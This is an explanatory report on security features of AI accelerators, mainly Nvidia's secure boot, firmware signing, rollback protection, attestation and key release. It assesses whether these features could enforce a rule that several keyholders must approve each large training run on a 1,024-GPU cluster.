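# Security features in current AI accelerators and their use for multi-party control

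## What a chip would need in order to obey several keyholders

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). To train a large model, a developer connects thousands of accelerators into a cluster and runs them as one machine for weeks or months. Accelerators now on sale have security features, added for commercial reasons, that check their start-up software, prove their identity and shield customers' data. Some researchers want to go further and build clusters that start a large job only after several independent parties approve it.

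### Who controls a cluster

The owner of a chip has title to it, the operator runs the server it sits in, and the tenant rents time on it. Google fills all three roles when it trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Ownership is concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by the count in Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Ownership can also be hard to determine because outside investors and data center developers own part of some clusters, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

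A company that owns and operates its chips can start any training run it can afford. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that AI companies are themselves a "tier of risk" because they control large data centers, train the most advanced models and reach many millions of users (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) had earlier sketched a technical answer, in which chips would process a workload only once all of a set of parties had signed it cryptographically. The precedent it gave was the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that takes more than one authorized person to open. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) applied the idea to an agreement between states and noted a side benefit, that smuggled chips lose their value if nobody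 will approve their use.

The proposal spreads power by stopping any one actor from going ahead alone, but it also gives great power to everyone who holds a veto, and veto-holders have blocked many useful things in other fields. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged this drawback and thought the proposal might be justified only in extreme scenarios. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated multiparty control "speculative", the lowest of four grades of feasibility, and found no prototype.

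### A cluster of 1,024 GPUs

Suppose a company owns and operates 1,024 H100s and trains its own models on them. A law or a contract requires at least three of five keyholders to approve each large training run. A keyholder is a party whose cryptographic approval is needed before something may run. The five are the company, its national regulator, an independent auditor, the regulator of a second country and an international body. Small jobs need no approval.

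The cluster is small by current standards. If its chips reach 30% of their peak speed, the rate Sastry and colleagues assume for an H100, it performs about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate it would need a little over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations. Ansari explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above that total. On Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough for some 1,700 such clusters. But even with a cluster this small, the main difficulty is that the party under restraint has the chips in its own building.

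### The cryptographic parts

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same result. Changing one letter in a chip's firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chip, produces a completely different hash.

A *digital signature* shows who approved a piece of data. The signer makes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but cannot produce one. If the auditor signs "run 17 may start" and the company changes 17 to 18, the check fails.

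A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, which the key alone does not show. Certificates can form a *certificate chain*. For example, the chip maker's main key signs a certificate for a product line's key, which in turn signs a certificate for GPU 612's key. A regulator who knows only the maker's main key can then verify that a message came from GPU 612 by checking the message's signature and each certificate in the chain.

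Each of these checks is only as reliable as whatever carries it out. If one program checks another, something else has to check the first. This chain ends at the *root of trust*, a small part of the chip that everyone trusts without a further check. The US standards institute NIST states in its glossary entry *roots of trust* that such parts must therefore be "secure by design". A typical root of trust is a short start-up program, fixed in the silicon, that checks the signature on the first piece of firmware.

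A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected area of a processor designed to stop the server's operator from reading or changing its contents. For example, a hospital could analyze patient records inside a TEE on a rented cloud server, and an administrator at the cloud company who looked into the server's memory would not be able to read them.

*Approval by m of n* means that any m of the n named keyholders can approve a run, and no smaller group can. With three of five, the company can still start a run after losing contact with two keyholders, but a thief with two stolen keys cannot. Blocking a run takes n − m + 1 refusals, which is three in the 1,024-GPU case but only one if every party must sign. Much of the dispute about vetoes is therefore about what m should be.

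Engineers can build a three-of-five rule in two ways. The chip can store five public keys and count valid signatures, or the keyholders can use a threshold scheme, in which each holds a share of one private key and three of them together compute a single signature. The second method suits a chip designed to check only one key, but the chip cannot verify that the key was properly divided. The NIST (2025) definition covers keys that "become" shared as well as keys shared from the start, and a party that once had the whole key may have kept a copy. Standards for these schemes are at an early stage. NIST published its first call for threshold schemes, by Brandão and Peralta, in January 2026 and was still hearing preview talks in October.

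### Secrecy, proof and refusal

A chip can keep data secret, prove what it runs, or refuse to run. It can do any one of these without the others, but people use the word "secure" for all three, which causes a lot of confusion.

A TEE's secrecy protects a tenant from an operator. In the 1,024-GPU case the company is both tenant and operator, so a TEE gives the five keyholders no control over it. On rented chips, secrecy may make oversight harder, because a cloud company that cannot inspect a customer's job has fewer ways to detect a forbidden one.

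Proof takes the form of attestation, a signed report that identifies the chip and its current firmware and settings. A regulator can learn a great deal from such a report, but a GPU that reports a forbidden configuration keeps computing, and any consequence, such as a fine or an inspection, has to come from outside. A developer can withhold the key to an encrypted model until the chip provides a satisfactory report. This protects the developer's model but does not stop the chip's owner from training a different model on the chip.

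Ansari sorts hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and places multiparty control under verification, although a chip that refuses to work until enough parties have signed is enforcing a condition. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) divides enforcement into fixed rules and discretionary enforcement. A fixed rule, such as a ceiling on training computation, is generally the same for everyone, and the chip applies it on its own. Discretionary enforcement requires some authority's approval. The keyholders in the 1,024-GPU case have this discretion, so they can weigh facts that no chip can measure, such as whether the company passed an audit. They can also treat one company worse than another for no good reason, and requiring three signatures gives some protection against that.

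### Six requirements

What would the 1,024 GPUs need in order to refuse reliably? Six things, each of which closes a way around the rule.

1. *A unique identity.* Each GPU needs a private key that never leaves it and a certificate from the maker. Without them the keyholders cannot know that they are approving a run on the 1,024 GPUs they have listed, and not on a few thousand undeclared ones or on a program that imitates a GPU.

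2. *Checking code that the owner cannot replace.* A company that could install its own firmware would install a version without the check. If the chip accepts only firmware that its maker has signed, as Nvidia's GPUs do, that route is closed, but the maker acquires the power the owner has lost. A maker that can issue new firmware alone can also abolish the three-of-five rule alone, and the five keyholders then depend on a sixth party. Petrie and colleagues would therefore allow a quorum of states to control changes to the rules. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would fix the keyholders' public keys in the circuit itself, where no update can reach them.

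3. *Refusal by default.* It is tempting to imagine a "stop" signal that the keyholders send when something goes wrong. The owner decides what information reaches the chip, however, and can block the signal by unplugging a cable. Petrie and colleagues conclude that a permission that runs out is the only reliable off-switch. In Petrie's design, a counter in the chip stands at zero when the power comes on. A valid license raises it, each authorized operation lowers it by one, and at zero the chip stops. The price is fragility, since a broken network link or a lost set of keys would idle an honest company's cluster too. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, and backup copies of the keys in several places.

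4. *Approval from several independent signers.* The chip must check that three different keyholders have approved, by counting signatures or through a threshold scheme. A rule under which a license from any one of five governments is enough, which Petrie and colleagues also mention as an option, would not do, because the most permissive government would decide every case. Nor do three keys in one company's safe amount to three keyholders, and no chip can detect that arrangement. Ansari lists more questions that nobody has settled: who selects the signers, how they manage their keys, and what happens when one of them does not answer.

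5. *Approvals that expire and are bound to a device and a job.* Otherwise the company could save the approval it received in March and use it again in June. The usual defense is a nonce, a number used only once. The chip generates a random one and sends it out, the keyholders sign it together with their approval, and the chip accepts no approval that carries any other number. The owner can safely deliver these messages, since changing one would spoil the signature. Petrie calculates that with nonces of 128 bits, the chance that a new one matches any of 36 trillion earlier licenses is about 10⁻²⁵.

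A nonce ties an approval to one chip and one occasion, but not to a purpose. Petrie's license grants a quantity of computation, which the owner may use for anything. To approve a particular run, the keyholders would also have to sign a hash of its code, list of GPUs and total computation. They would need to know enough about the run to judge it, and the company will want to keep some of that information secret. The chips would also have to determine whether their work belongs to the approved run, which is hard because each one handles only about a thousandth of it and the company could present one large job as many small ones.

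Expiry also creates work, because a 90-day run with three-day licenses needs 30 rounds of renewal. If each of 1,024 GPUs needs its own license, the run requires 30,720 licenses with three signatures each. The keyholders' computers would have to sign these automatically after people had made the decision once, and those computers would become targets for theft.

6. *Resistance to an owner who holds the hardware.* The company can put a GPU on a laboratory bench. It can disturb the voltage at the moment of a check in the hope that the chip skips it, read secrets from the chip's power consumption, or edit the circuit with a focused beam of ions. Petrie takes as the main adversary a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more, and as the harder one a state that does so openly. Petrie and colleagues would seal chip and checking processor in an enclosure that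 erases their keys when someone breaks in, and want it to withstand states. Ansari considers that the wrong standard and asks only that tampering leave evidence, as in the inspection of nuclear sites. For the 1,024 GPUs Ansari's standard may well be enough, provided that inspectors can enter the building and that the company has something to lose if they find a broken seal. It is no help with a stolen pallet of GPUs that no inspector will ever see.

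## Secure boot and firmware signing on Nvidia GPUs

Nvidia's GPUs already come close to meeting one of these requirements, that the owner cannot replace the code that does the checking. Each time an H100 starts, *secure boot* requires every piece of its firmware to carry a valid signature before it runs. That firmware would be the most natural place for a three-of-five rule. Whether the rule would hold depends on who can sign firmware and whether the company with the 1,024 H100s could keep using its current firmware.

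### How an H100 starts

Besides the thousands of cores that do arithmetic, the H100 has several small processors that manage the chip and start in a fixed order. An Nvidia engineer gave the order on the company's developer forum, in reply to a question about the H100's root of trust.

Some Nvidia boards have an external root of trust, a separate chip beside the GPU that starts first. This chip, Microchip's CEC1736 controller, controls the flash memory that stores the board's firmware and handles every update to it. The chip reads the next processor's firmware from flash, authenticates it and loads it.

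The next stage is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which is inside the GPU. It first runs a short program fixed in the silicon, which checks the FSP's firmware. This is the firmware's second check, or its only one on a board without the external chip. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts as soon as the power comes on. It finishes its own secure boot before the server loads the GPU driver, the software the operating system uses to control the GPU.

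The third processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), sets up the GPU and manages its resources. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traced the start-up of an H100 and found that the GSP's firmware usually comes with the driver rather than from the board's flash. The driver places the firmware in the server's ordinary memory, where the owner can alter it, so the GPU has to check it at each start. The driver sends the FSP a message with the memory address of a small first program, the program's hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP copies the program and verifies the signature. If the signature is valid, the program runs, copies the main GSP firmware into the GPU's own memory and checks that firmware before starting it.

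The FSP receives the public key in the same message as the signature, so it must compare the key with something fixed in the chip, most likely a hash of Nvidia's key. Otherwise, the company could sign altered firmware with a key it generated itself, and the FSP would accept it. The kernel documentation does not mention this comparison.

SEC2, a security processor that decrypts incoming data and verifies commands when the GPU protects a tenant's work, comes last in the engineer's order. The GSP is supposed to start it, but Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University could not confirm how, because the handoff takes place inside the chip. They had added logging to Nvidia's open-source driver, intercepted calls from Nvidia's closed software and compared the results with the company's patents. This method shows what the driver sends to each processor but not what passes between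 the processors.

It is unclear which processor sets up the GPU's confidential mode and handles its signed reports. Nvidia staff said in a 2023 talk that the FSP does both, while the company's patents describe SEC2 doing both. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. That is reasonable for a tenant who has decided to trust Nvidia, but a regulator who wanted to inspect the code that enforces a three-of-five rule would first have to know which processor runs it.

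### From Volta to Vera Rubin

Nvidia built up these checks over several generations. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI* starts its history with the Volta-generation V100, which authenticates its firmware with the cipher AES. AES is symmetric, so the key that checks firmware can also approve it, and anyone who extracted the key from one chip could forge firmware for every chip that shared it. Public-key signatures remove this weakness because the chip doesn't hold the signing key. Nvidia was using them by the Ampere generation, and the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes start-up code of that period stored with several 3,072-bit RSA signatures.

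Nvidia began encrypting firmware with the T4, of the Turing generation. According to Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, this was meant to stop attackers from reading the firmware in search of flaws. Encryption also blocks people with legitimate reasons to read it, such as an auditor checking that it contains no hidden exception to a rule. Ampere systems added the external chip, which Nertney describes as a check on whether firmware is still valid or Nvidia has revoked it. Nvidia also lists countermeasures against fault injection, a family of bench attacks that includes disturbing the voltage, among the features of Turing and Ampere. Nvidia does not explain in the list how the countermeasures work, so outsiders cannot judge how much effort the owner of 1,024 GPUs would need to defeat them.

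Hopper, the generation of the H100, introduced what Nvidia calls an on-die root of trust. Earlier GPUs already verified their most privileged code in hardware, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. Turing, Ampere and Ada GPUs started the boot chain from the SEC2 processor, as the Nvidia engineer John Hubbard explained in a 2026 change to the Linux driver. Hopper moved this job to a dedicated processor, the FSP, and shortened the chain. It also added *measured boot*, in which the chip records a hash of each component as it starts. Secure boot stops unsigned firmware, and these hashes let someone find out later which signed version ran.

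Blackwell, the next generation, keeps this design. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that GPUs of both generations execute only firmware signed by Nvidia. Nvidia's release notes for the DGX GB200 NVL72, a rack of Blackwell GPUs, list separate firmware for the external root of trust, so that chip is still part of the system.

But the signatures have changed. In a June 2026 message to other Linux developers, Timur Tabi listed their lengths for several chips. The H100's chip has a signature and a public key of 384 bytes each, which fits 3,072-bit RSA. Blackwell's GB100 has a 96-byte signature and a 97-byte key, the sizes one would expect from the elliptic curve P-384. That scheme would be stronger than the old one, with signatures a quarter as long. At least one smaller chip in the list, GB10B, has the old lengths.

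SEC2 may also be regaining some of its earlier role. Gu and colleagues infer from the driver's code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell in much the way the FSP does. The Linux kernel documentation describes Hopper and Blackwell as starting up without SEC2. Both accounts may be correct, but for different chips. In the forum thread *DGX Spark GB10 GPU fails to initialize*, the owner of a small Blackwell desktop computer reported a failure in a step labeled SEC2 secure boot.

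There is little public evidence on Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor. Tabi's list includes a chip labeled GR100, presumably Rubin, with the same lengths as GB100. This suggests that Rubin uses the same kind of signature and a similar first step, but the rest of the chain could differ.

### Old firmware with a valid signature

Suppose Nvidia signs a version of its firmware in 2024 and finds a serious flaw in it in 2026. The old version's signature remains mathematically valid. An attacker could try to reinstall that version, which is called a rollback, to exploit the flaw again. A company could do the same to avoid a rule added in newer firmware.

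The usual defense against rollback is a minimum version number that can only go up. Nvidia's *Rollback Protection* describes this method for Jetson, its small computers for robots and other devices. The chip stores the minimum in fuses, tiny elements that software can change from 0 to 1 but never back, and compares it with the software's version number. If the minimum is 5, version 4 will not start, even with a valid signature.

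How far the data-center GPUs apply this method is less clear. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that confidential mode is meant to withstand but don't describe the mechanism. For the chain that starts from SEC2, the Linux kernel documentation's *TLV Tags in Nova Firmware Images* describes a firmware file with several signatures, and the driver uses a fuse value in the chip to pick the right one. Nvidia could presumably retire old files by burning a fuse, because those files would contain no signature for the new value. The entry for the first GSP program on Hopper and later chips has a hash, a key and a signature but no fuse version. If these GPUs enforce a minimum version for that program, the check is not visible from the driver.

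Nvidia's manuals for administrators suggest that firmware can often be downgraded. The instructions for *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade* on the DGX H100, a server with eight H100s, are to set a flag on the server's management controller, install the older package and clear the flag. The flag appears to switch off a version check in the update software, and the older package still needs Nvidia's signature. But the owner controls the flag, so this check would not stop an owner from installing an older version.

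Nvidia documents some limits on returning to older firmware. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, customers who use the security modes on Hopper systems with firmware 1.8.0 or later will find that a return to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". This could mean that the hardware refuses the older version, or only that Nvidia will not help if something goes wrong. The *Known Issues* page for the DGX B200, a Blackwell server, describes a clearer limit. After the July 2026 package is installed, the firmware of the retimer, a part that refreshes electrical signals, cannot be downgraded with the rest. Nvidia calls this a design limitation, and it applies to the retimer, not the GPU.

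In its automotive chips, Nvidia shares control over the minimum firmware version with the manufacturer that builds the chip into a product. According to Nvidia's documentation for its Tegra chips, the minimum version for Nvidia's own software is the sum of the values in two sets of fuses, one belonging to Nvidia and the other to the manufacturer. The manufacturer can therefore rule out old Nvidia firmware, but it cannot write new firmware or attach other conditions to it.

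### Can an owner decline an update?

Nvidia leaves it to owners to update the firmware on its data-center GPUs. The owner of a DGX B200 has to download the firmware from a support portal and install it on the whole tray of GPUs at once. B200s with very old firmware need an intermediate version first because the data formats changed. The *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* sends owners to the same portal, so H100s already in service also get new firmware only if someone chooses to install it.

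With servers from other makers, the update may come through the vendor. In the forum thread *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, two customers found that their GPUs had board firmware version 96.00.30, but confidential computing needed at least 96.00.68. One eventually got the new version from the vendor. The external root of trust has its own firmware. On one Dell server with H100s, updating it failed because the server's own secure boot was on, and Dell's remedy in its *PowerEdge* support article was to turn secure boot off.

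The company with 1,024 H100s could therefore very probably stay on older firmware. The start-up chain, as Nvidia and the Linux developers describe it, does not require a recent version, a new approval or a connection to Nvidia. Because the GSP firmware comes with the driver, a company that stops updating one generally stops updating both, and so misses security fixes and support for new software. It may also lose confidential computing, which matters to a cloud company with cautious customers but hardly at all to a developer training its own models in its own building. Such a developer could keep the same software for a whole training run, and probably for several.

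A three-of-five rule sent out as an update would therefore bind only the owners who agreed to install it. Nvidia could bind buyers of new GPUs by installing the rule at the factory and setting the fuses so that no earlier firmware would start. For GPUs already sold, a law could require owners to install the update and prove which version they run. That proof would have to come from signed reports and inspectors, since these GPUs will start with either version.

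### Nvidia as the only signer

The H100 accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia, and no regulator, auditor or owner can add a second required signature. The certificates for the external root of trust also all lead back to Nvidia, and *NVIDIA Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* rules out certificates from anyone else. By contrast, Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design backed by several cloud companies, lets the owner endorse code too.

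Nvidia could thus add or remove a three-of-five check without asking the keyholders. Some of the mechanisms needed for restrictions already exist. The FSP manages a set of switches, called "knobs" in the Linux kernel documentation, that change how the GPU behaves without new firmware. These include knobs for confidential mode and for the configuration of NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs that large training runs rely on. A knob that required outside approval would be a new feature, but it would build on the existing ability to turn GPU functions on and off.

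In February 2021, Nvidia limited the RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card, to half its normal speed when mining cryptocurrencies such as Ethereum, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*. Miners had a strong financial motive to defeat the limit, and a year later a hacking group was offering a bypass for sale.

The hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network in February 2022. It took about a terabyte of files, including source code for drivers and GPU firmware, according to TechPowerUp's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code* (2022). It also stole certificates that Nvidia uses to sign Windows software. TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* reports that criminals soon used them to make malware look like Nvidia's software. One certificate dated from 2014, but Windows still accepted it.

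Those certificates authenticate programs on a PC. Reports of the theft do not mention the keys that sign GPU firmware, and the thieves' behavior suggests that they lacked them. In a message reproduced by the security company Venafi, Lapsus$ demanded that Nvidia issue firmware to remove the limiter from all its 30-series cards. The group would have had less need to demand this if it could sign firmware itself. The bypass it advertised weakens this inference a little, although a bypass need not involve forged firmware.

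An attacker could also exploit any flaws in the code that checks signatures. Gu and colleagues reported several weaknesses to Nvidia, but these concern data that passes between CPU and GPU after start-up, not the signature checks. This is only mildly reassuring, because they could not read the firmware that performs the checks.

A theft of the firmware key would do far more damage than the 2022 theft. Whoever held the key could sign a version of the firmware without the three-of-five rule, and every GPU that accepts the key would run it. Nvidia could retire the key if it had built the chips to accept a replacement. If the only trusted key is fixed in the silicon, GPUs already sold would remain vulnerable to forged firmware for as long as they work. Splitting the key among several keyholders would make theft harder and prevent Nvidia from changing the rule alone.

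## Device identity and attestation

Attestation is a signed report from the GPU that includes its firmware version. A law requiring owners to install new GPU firmware would have to rely on these reports to check which version each GPU runs. For the keyholders of the 1,024 H100s, attestation is probably the most useful feature the chips already have, even though a GPU that fails the check keeps computing.

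### Two keys and five certificates

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique *device identity key* into fuses on each GPU, and nobody can change it later. Gu and colleagues conclude from Nvidia's patents that only SEC2 can read the key, although they match its certificate to the GSP's fixed start-up program.

The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the *attestation key*, rather than with its identity key. It derives the attestation key pair at each start from a fused secret and hashes of its firmware. It then signs the new public key with the identity key, as described in *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI inside CPU and GPU TEEs. Different firmware produces a different attestation key, so if a flaw in one firmware version leaks the key, an update gives the GPU a new one. Someone who stole the old key should not be able to use it to imitate the new firmware, because the key's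 certificate contains a firmware identifier that has to match the report.

A *verifier*, the program that checks a report, needs five certificates. The GPU supplies two, for its attestation key and its identity key. The driver supplies the other three, for the Nvidia authority that provisions GPUs, the product model and Nvidia's root. A root certificate is signed with its own key, so anyone can make a plausible one, and a doctored driver could supply a complete false chain. The verifier therefore discards the driver's copy of the root and uses its own.

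The GPU's certificates practically never expire. A sample result for Blackwell GPUs from Intel's Trust Authority, a service that checks CPUs and GPUs together, shows a certificate chain valid until December 31, 9999 (Intel, 2026). So Nvidia has to revoke a certificate to withdraw a GPU's identity.

### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose the independent auditor wants to check GPU 612. The auditor's verifier generates a random 32-byte nonce and sends it to the company's server. The GPU has to include the nonce in its report, so the company cannot pass off an old report as new.

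The verifier first checks the signatures in the certificate chain and queries Nvidia's revocation service for the status of the certificates. If the chain is valid, the verifier requests the report, which the driver fetches from the GPU. The report follows SPDM, an industry standard for devices to identify themselves to each other. The report consists mainly of 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component or group of settings, and a block that identifies the driver and board firmware versions. The verifier checks the report's signature and nonce.

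A valid signature shows that a genuine GPU produced these 64 hashes, but the verifier needs expected values to compare them with. Nvidia publishes these in signed files, one for each driver version and one for each version of the board firmware. The verifier downloads the two files that fit GPU 612, checks the certificates that come with them and compares the hashes with the expected values. If any hash doesn't match, it concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

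The name "driver measurements" is misleading. In the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported loading a modified driver and still passing the check. According to a reply, the GPU measures its board firmware, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU. Verifying the driver requires the CPU's own attestation. If Nvidia put a three-of-five rule in GPU firmware, the auditor could confirm from the GPU's report that it was there. If the rule were in the driver, the company could remove it and GPU 612's report would still pass the check.

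A mismatch can occur without tampering. Nvidia has repaired some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes their measurements. Nvidia warns in an advisory that these GPUs can fail attestation with drivers older than version 550.127.05, although they "continue operating normally". A regulator that treated every failed report as a violation could wrongly accuse companies whose GPUs had been repaired.

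A GPU in confidential mode cannot run any work until the user or the management system puts it in the *ready state*. According to the documentation for Nvidia's attestation software, they must do this explicitly, even after a successful attestation. The one-line command requires no evidence that an attestation has happened. Google Cloud's *Verify Confidential Computing is enabled on GPUs* tells customers to enter it after each reboot and includes no attestation step.

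The ready state is still relevant because a GPU in confidential mode does not work without it. Nvidia (2025) warns administrators not to switch it off after attestation, since the driver will then fail to load until they reset the virtual machine. If the GPU accepted the command to set the ready state only with three valid signatures, the keyholders would have much of the control they want. At present the virtual machine's administrator controls the setting, and in the 1,024-GPU case that administrator works for the company. The company can also avoid the ready state by turning confidential mode off.

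Blackwell GPUs can produce an attestation report with confidential mode off, through a software library called Corelib, according to Nvidia's *Introduction* to it. Whether the H100 can is less clear. Nvidia's newer software offers attestation outside confidential mode on "supported" GPUs, but Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, written for an older version, tells users who cannot retrieve a report to make sure the mode is on. The keyholders might have to require confidential mode just to get reports.

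### What the report leaves out

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every field in the result of an attestation. The fields include the type of GPU, its unique identifier, the versions of its driver and board firmware, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is off, and the outcome of each check. None of them describes the AI model on the GPU, the job it is running or how much computation it has done. If a GPU runs a small translation model in the morning and its share of a forbidden training run in the afternoon, the attestation reports from the two jobs will differ only in the nonce and the signature. Each report also describes a single moment, so it cannot show what the GPU did earlier.

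An operator has to rely on the CPU to prove which model is running. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service whose attested software image contains hashes of the approved model files. At start-up, a program in the image compares the downloaded files with these hashes and loads the model only if they match. A user who has verified the image therefore knows which model is answering. *PAL\*M* (2026), which covers proving properties of large models, likewise uses the H100's report only for the GPU's own configuration.

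The same method could in principle cover a training run if the image included software that counts operations and reports the total. The keyholders would have to review that software, and the company would have to let them.

The attestation report also does not identify the GPU's owner. The certificates show that Nvidia made GPU 612, but to find out who owns it, a regulator would need a register of GPU identifiers and owners, compiled from sales records or inspections. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation does not cover the machine's physical location, and estimating that requires other tools, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. A GPU in an undeclared building also does not have to send a report to anyone.

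### Local and remote verification

A tenant can check whether a rented GPU is genuine with a local verifier, a program that usually runs in the tenant's virtual machine. If the company runs the verifier, the result is no use to the auditor, because the company could alter the program to output a false pass. The auditor needs either the signed report itself, with a nonce the auditor chose, or a result signed by someone the auditor trusts.

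Nvidia offers attestation results through its Remote Attestation Service. The user sends evidence to the service, which compares it with the reference values and returns a signed token. Other software can then check one signature instead of 64 records. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service, it runs in an attested enclave in the cloud. One of its error codes refers to a "Nitro attestation document", which suggests that the enclave is Amazon's. If so, a user who relies on the token would have to trust Amazon's hardware as well as Nvidia's.

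Intel's Trust Authority verifies the CPU's evidence itself and by default forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia. It accepts up to eight GPUs per request, so a cluster of 1,024 GPUs would need 128 requests. If Nvidia's service is down, Trust Authority returns an error instead of a token, and a long delay can cause the nonce to expire.

Local verification reduces this dependence but does not remove it. Nvidia's *Integration Options* advertises "zero network dependencies after setup" for the local method, but the same comparison rates its network dependency as medium. The second description seems closer to the truth, since Intel explains that the local verifier it can use still gets its reference values and revocation data from Nvidia. An auditor could save the reference files, which stay the same for a given version, but a saved revocation answer goes out of date. For sites without an internet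 connection, Nvidia sells Trust Outpost, which stores both kinds of data locally. Access requires an agreement with Nvidia, according to its *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

Nvidia also controls who can use the public services. It announced that from August 15, 2025 it would require access keys and slow down requests without one. The terms of the research tier rule out production use, so a regulator would presumably need a commercial license. The remote service also collects IP addresses and the identity of each GPU it checks, so Nvidia would learn which GPUs the regulator checks.

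### How key release turns a report into a gate

The GPU itself never enforces the result of attestation, although Nvidia's overview of these services calls attestation a "gatekeeper". When measurements do not match and the usual remedies fail, the troubleshooting guide advises the user to stop using the system and find a replacement that passes, but nothing enforces this advice. A failed attestation has an effect only if someone else responds by withholding data or a key that the GPU's user needs.

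Nvidia's *Attestation* describes a reference design for automated key release. A virtual machine sends evidence about its CPU and GPU to a broker, such as the program Trustee, which releases a secret if the evidence satisfies the secret owner's policy.

Suppose the auditor holds the only key to an encrypted model, and the company wants to run that model on one of its servers. The CPU's part in the exchange below follows *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), which protects small add-ons to a model this way. Nvidia's design adds the GPU reports.

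1. The company starts a *confidential virtual machine*, a whole virtual machine inside the CPU's TEE. Software in it generates a key pair for an encrypted connection and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. The auditor's key-release service connects and sends a new 32-byte nonce.
3. The virtual machine collects a signed report from each GPU. It also hashes the nonce together with the connection's public key and some details of the session. The CPU puts the resulting 64 bytes in its own signed report.
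4. The service checks that the CPU is genuine, that the virtual machine runs approved software and that the GPUs match Nvidia's reference values. It then recomputes the 64 bytes to make sure that the report belongs to this connection. Without this step, the company could show the report of an honest machine and receive the key on another.
5. If every check succeeds, the service sends a 256-bit key over the connection. The virtual machine decrypts the model in protected memory and loads it onto the GPUs. If any check fails, the service sends nothing, and the company is left with a file it cannot read.

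Some systems leave the GPU check to the virtual machine. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, the attested image contains a GPU verifier, and the program that runs the model starts only after the GPU passes the verifier's check. The remote user then only has to check the CPU's report. This is simpler, but the user gets no evidence directly from the GPU, and a compromised CPU could hide a GPU that would fail the check.

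The secret can also protect more than a model. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), it is the key to the virtual machine's entire disk, and the machine cannot finish starting without it. *C8s* (2026), a design for managing confidential workloads, has a mode that also sends each request to the customer's own server, where the customer can refuse it even if all the attestation evidence is valid. This gives the customer discretionary approval as the only keyholder. The key could instead be split among five parties so that approval requires any three of them.

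A company the auditor turns down can still use its GPUs for something else. Approval is also hard to revoke, because once the service has sent the key, it is in the virtual machine's memory. The service can require a new attestation for each session, but this helps only if the approved software erases the key when a session ends. All of this assumes that nobody has forged the attestation reports or relayed them from another machine.

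The bigger problem is that a company training a new model from scratch may not need a secret that someone else holds. It has its own code and data, and the starting weights are random numbers. Key release would restrain the company only if the keyholders controlled something the training run needs, such as an encrypted dataset that the company has no other copy of. It is difficult to see how they could be sure of that for a model the company developed itself.

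### What revoking a certificate would do

If Nvidia learns that a GPU was stolen and revokes the GPU's certificate, Nvidia's revocation service then returns the status "revoked" to any verifier that queries it. Attestation fails, key-release services that require a good status send no more keys, and a careful tenant rents a different GPU.

Verifiers that rely on saved answers learn of changes later. Each answer includes the time the service produced it, so a verifier can reject old ones. A verifier can also add a nonce to its query to make sure the answer is new. The sample query in Nvidia's *API Documentation* leaves out the nonce and doesn't check the answer's signature, so a working system that copied it could be fooled by an earlier answer. The current version of Nvidia's attestation results reports on both the nonce check and the signature check.

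GPU 612 would keep working after revocation, because verifiers check the revocation service but secure boot does not. It would finish its current job and start again the next day. Keys it had already helped to unlock would stay unlocked. Revocation would therefore hurt a cloud company whose customers ask for attestation, but would have little effect on a developer that uses its own GPUs for its own models.

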